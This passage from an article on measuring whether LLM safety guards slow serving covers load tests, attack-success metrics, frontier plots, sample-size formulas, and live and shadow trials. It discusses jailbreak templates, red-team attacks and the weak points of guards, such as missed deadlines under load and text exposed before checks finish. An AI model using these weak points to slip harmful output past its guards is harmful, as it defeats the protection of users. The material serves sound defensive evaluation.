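The testing program can itself be the bottleneck. Chandrasekar and Kramberger of Google sent 1,000 requests per second to a simulated server that answered almost instantly. Tools that ran as a single process added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay, and the load-testing tool that comes with vLLM reached only 146 requests per second. Their own tool, which splits the work among many processes, added 0.63 milliseconds. This error is much less likely to affect a test at 15 requests per second than a test of a whole data centre.

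To choose the arrival rates, the tester can follow their advice and raise the rate step by step until the service saturates. If the slowest of the 36 combinations saturates at 16 requests per second, rates of 8, 12 and 15 put it at 50%, 75% and 94% load. The tester should use the same rates for all the combinations, because the aim is to compare services that meet the same demand with the same chips.

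### What to record

For every request, the tester logs:

- the time to the first visible token and the total time, reported as medians, p95 and p99
- whether an attack succeeded, judged on all the text that reached the user, including anything shown before a guard cut the answer off
- exposure, in tokens
- whether a harmless request failed, and whether the guard, the model or an overloaded server caused the failure
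- the score on exam questions
- whether the guard finished in time, and what the service did if it didn't

The experiment should sample answers randomly at the service's normal temperature. Temperature zero could hide the kind of software fault that affects refusals, and it overstates speed. On identical hardware, Chandrasekar and Kramberger measured 6,767 tokens per second at temperature zero and 5,573 at 0.7.

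### Plotting the frontier

Hu and colleagues show how to choose between configurations when two goals conflict. They tested the same filter in different places, using 1,250 conversations that trained annotators wrote to include many harmful requests.

| Where the filter runs | Safe, relevant answer shown | Harmful answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| On the prompt | 47.8% | 1.28% |
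| On the answer | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| On both | 45.8% | 0.96% |

The team sets a ceiling on harmful answers and picks the most useful configuration below it. With a ceiling of 2.5%, the team picks the configuration that filters the answer. With a ceiling of 1%, only filtering both the prompt and the answer qualifies, and it loses almost half of the useful answers. The table can't be used to tell whether safety slows responses, because the team measured parts of the delay under different conditions and never measured the user's whole wait.

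To compare speed and safety, the tester first discards any combination that refuses too many harmless prompts or scores clearly worse on the exam questions. The tester then plots the rest on a separate chart for each arrival rate, with p99 time to first visible token on one axis and attack success on the other. The frontier joins the combinations that no other combination improves on in one measure without being worse in the other. For example, if adding speculative decoding to blocking checks shortens the wait from 1.3 seconds to 1.1 and attack success stays at 8%, blocking checks without speculative decoding are not on the frontier.

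To show that one combination beats another on both axes, the tester needs a significant difference on each. Requiring both makes a false claim less likely, so each test can use the usual 5% threshold without correction. If the two combinations perform equally on one axis, as in the example, the tester needs an equivalence test to show that. For p99, the unit of comparison is the block rather than the request, because requests in the same block share a queue and slow down together.

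With 12 combinations at each arrival rate, there are 66 pairs to compare, and some will look different by chance. To guard against this, the experiment can use half the prompts to pick the frontier and the other half to measure it. Fixed prompts also don't test whether attackers can adapt to a defence, so human attackers should then try to break the combinations on the frontier without knowing which one they are attacking, as in OpenAI's study of reasoning time.

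### How many prompts

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If separate sets of prompts go to the two configurations, the number needed for each is

prompts per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the attack success rates and 7.85 comes from the two risk levels. For a rise from 10% to 11%,

7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 14,700

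Running the same prompts under both configurations takes far fewer, because most prompts give the same result twice and add no noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case. Let w be the share of prompts where the attack succeeds only under the new configuration, and b the share where it succeeds only under the old one. The formula can then take the form

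prompts = 7.85 × [w + b − (w − b)²] ÷ (w − b)²

The rise of one percentage point is w − b, so the number depends on how many prompts change in total.

| Prompts that change (w, b) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each arm | 14,700 per arm |
| 10% (5.5%, 4.5%) | 7,800 |
| 5% (3%, 2%) | 3,900 |
| 2% (1.5%, 0.5%) | 1,600 |

The 4,000 attacks in each block are therefore enough if no more than about 5% of prompts change outcome. In Kotawala's comparison of 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Two configurations of the same model agree much more often than two different models do, so the saving here should be larger.

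Random sampling makes this harder, since a prompt can get different answers from the same configuration. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise and recommends sampling each prompt several times instead. The three passes give three answers per prompt under each combination. When one model runs under two configurations, the prompts' difficulty mostly cancels out, leaving mostly sampling noise, so three answers per prompt could cut the number of prompts needed to nearly a third. The total number of answers stays about the same, but good attack prompts are harder to get than answers.

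Attack prompts are also less independent than they look, since a set of 4,000 might consist of 100 harmful requests, each written into 40 jailbreak templates. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true margin of error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Offsetting this takes nine times as many questions. Adding new templates helps more than adding requests to the old ones.

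### Why live traffic needs so many more requests

Harmful answers are rare on a real service. To detect a rise from 0.05% to 0.06% of all requests, the formula for separate groups gives

7.85 × (0.0004998 + 0.0005996) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 860,000 requests per arm

Suppose one request in 200 is an attempt to extract harmful help and 10% of those attempts succeed, so successful attacks make up 0.05% of requests. If that share rises to 0.06%, the attack success rate has risen from 10% to 12%. A benchmark can detect that change with about 3,800 prompts per arm, because every prompt is an attack. The 860,000 live requests contain about 4,300 attacks, and the rest provide almost no information about attack success.

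Labelling errors increase the number of requests needed. If the program that labels answers wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the two measured rates become 0.15% and 0.16%, and the provider needs about 2.4 million requests per arm. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real requests from two days. They found that 0.0785% of displayed answers were harmful with filters on both prompt and answer, compared with 0.0798% with a filter on the answer alone, a difference of about two answers. Detecting a gap that small between separate groups of users would take about 73 million answers per group. Privacy rules also barred staff from reading the conversations, so only a program had labelled them.

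A benchmark measures how well a configuration resists a given set of attacks, and it can detect small changes with few resources. A live test measures how much harm reaches the public, which also depends on who uses the service. Only a live test can show whether ordinary users leave when answers slow down or whether attackers change tactics.

### Testing on real users

A provider could randomly assign accounts to background or blocking checks and compare the two groups on follow-up questions, refusals and harmful text shown. It would have to randomize by account rather than by request, because otherwise an attacker could reach the weaker setting by trying again.

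Giving some users weaker protection is harder to justify than running an ordinary product test, because a harmful answer may endanger people who never agreed to take part, even if the user wanted it. A reasonable rule is that no group gets less protection than the service already provides, so a provider would test only stronger or slower guards against its current one. For the most serious harms, such as weapons, every group would keep the strictest setting.

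A provider can also avoid the problem by randomising only the delay. Every user keeps the same guard, and the service delays some users' answers by an extra 100 or 300 milliseconds. The result shows how many users a slower guard would lose, and a benchmark shows how much it would improve safety. Tan and colleagues used this method on crowdworkers, who often took a long wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. Adding delay may therefore also make a provider's answers seem more considered than they are.

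An experiment would need a very large sample to detect the effect of a small delay. At the rate Chen and colleagues found on the French government's chatbot site, doubling the wait cuts follow-up questions from 23% to 21.7%, which a test could detect with about 16,000 conversations per group. Detecting the effect of an extra quarter of a second on that site's typical wait would take about 70 million.

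### Scoring traffic without acting on it

In a shadow deployment, a guard scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect what users see, as in Anthropic's month-long trial of its probe-based classifiers. Researchers could use the logs to measure how often the guard would have missed its deadline at busy hours. They could also compare the time of each verdict with the time the text went out, to measure how long text would be exposed before a background check finished and how long a blocking check would delay it.

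A provider can test a serving configuration the same way, by sending a copy of each request to a second configuration and showing the user only the first answer. The live comparison is then paired, but the provider has to generate a second answer to every request. If 0.015% of requests get a harmful answer only under the new configuration and 0.005% only under the old one, detecting the rise in the harmful-answer rate from 0.05% to 0.06% takes about 157,000 requests instead of 860,000 in each group.

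A shadow test doesn't block or delay anyone, so it can't measure whether attackers would reword blocked requests or whether users would leave because of the wait. The provider should count only the first flag in each conversation, because a real block might have ended the conversation there.

### What companies and researchers have published

No provider appears to have published a randomised live test of guard delay. The closest is an accidental experiment in Chen and colleagues' data. From March 2026, the French site randomly chose whether to answer a repeated prompt with a fresh answer or a stored one from the same model. The site's software was supposed to add pauses so that replays looked like normal writing, but a fault shortened them. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

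Replayed answers, which appeared all at once, won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer. Voters saw 265 stored texts both ways, and the same texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed text superficial or incorrect. The experiment didn't measure safety, and a blocking guard, unlike a replay, makes the user wait first. But a provider that compared blocking and streaming by user ratings could mistake a difference in presentation for a difference in quality, so graders should see all answers in the same form.

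OpenAI has evidence about speed from its live service that it hasn't published as a study. With GPT-5, it introduced a router that sent some ChatGPT requests to slower reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed the router for free users and the cheapest subscription four months later, after the router had reduced the number of daily users, according to a source familiar with the matter. Those requests all went to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant instead. The Decoder also reports OpenAI's claim that this model matches or beats its reasoning models on most safety benchmarks. If so, the service became faster without losing safety on most of those benchmarks, but OpenAI changed the model along with the speed, so we can't tell how speed alone affected safety.

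### Which results would count

The experiment would support a trade-off if, at a given load, the fastest combination let through clearly more attacks than a slower one, and no combination was both as fast as the first and as protective as the second. The tester should decide in advance how large a difference counts, for example one percentage point of attack success and 50 milliseconds of p99 latency. If the gap appears at 94% load but not at 50%, the tester should repeat the busiest runs with more chips. If the gap then disappears, a shortage of hardware caused it.

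One combination that is as fast as the fastest and as safe as the safest, within those margins, would refute the trade-off for that model, guard and hardware. Finding no significant difference would not be enough to refute it.

The combinations can also show which component provides the protection. If an 8-bit cache raises attack success by three percentage points without a guard but does not raise it with one, the guard is blocking the extra attacks that compression allows. The provider could then keep the faster cache, but would depend more heavily on a guard that can miss its deadline under load.

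Evidence of a trade-off would apply only to the techniques tested, and a provider would need to repeat the experiment when better ones appear.
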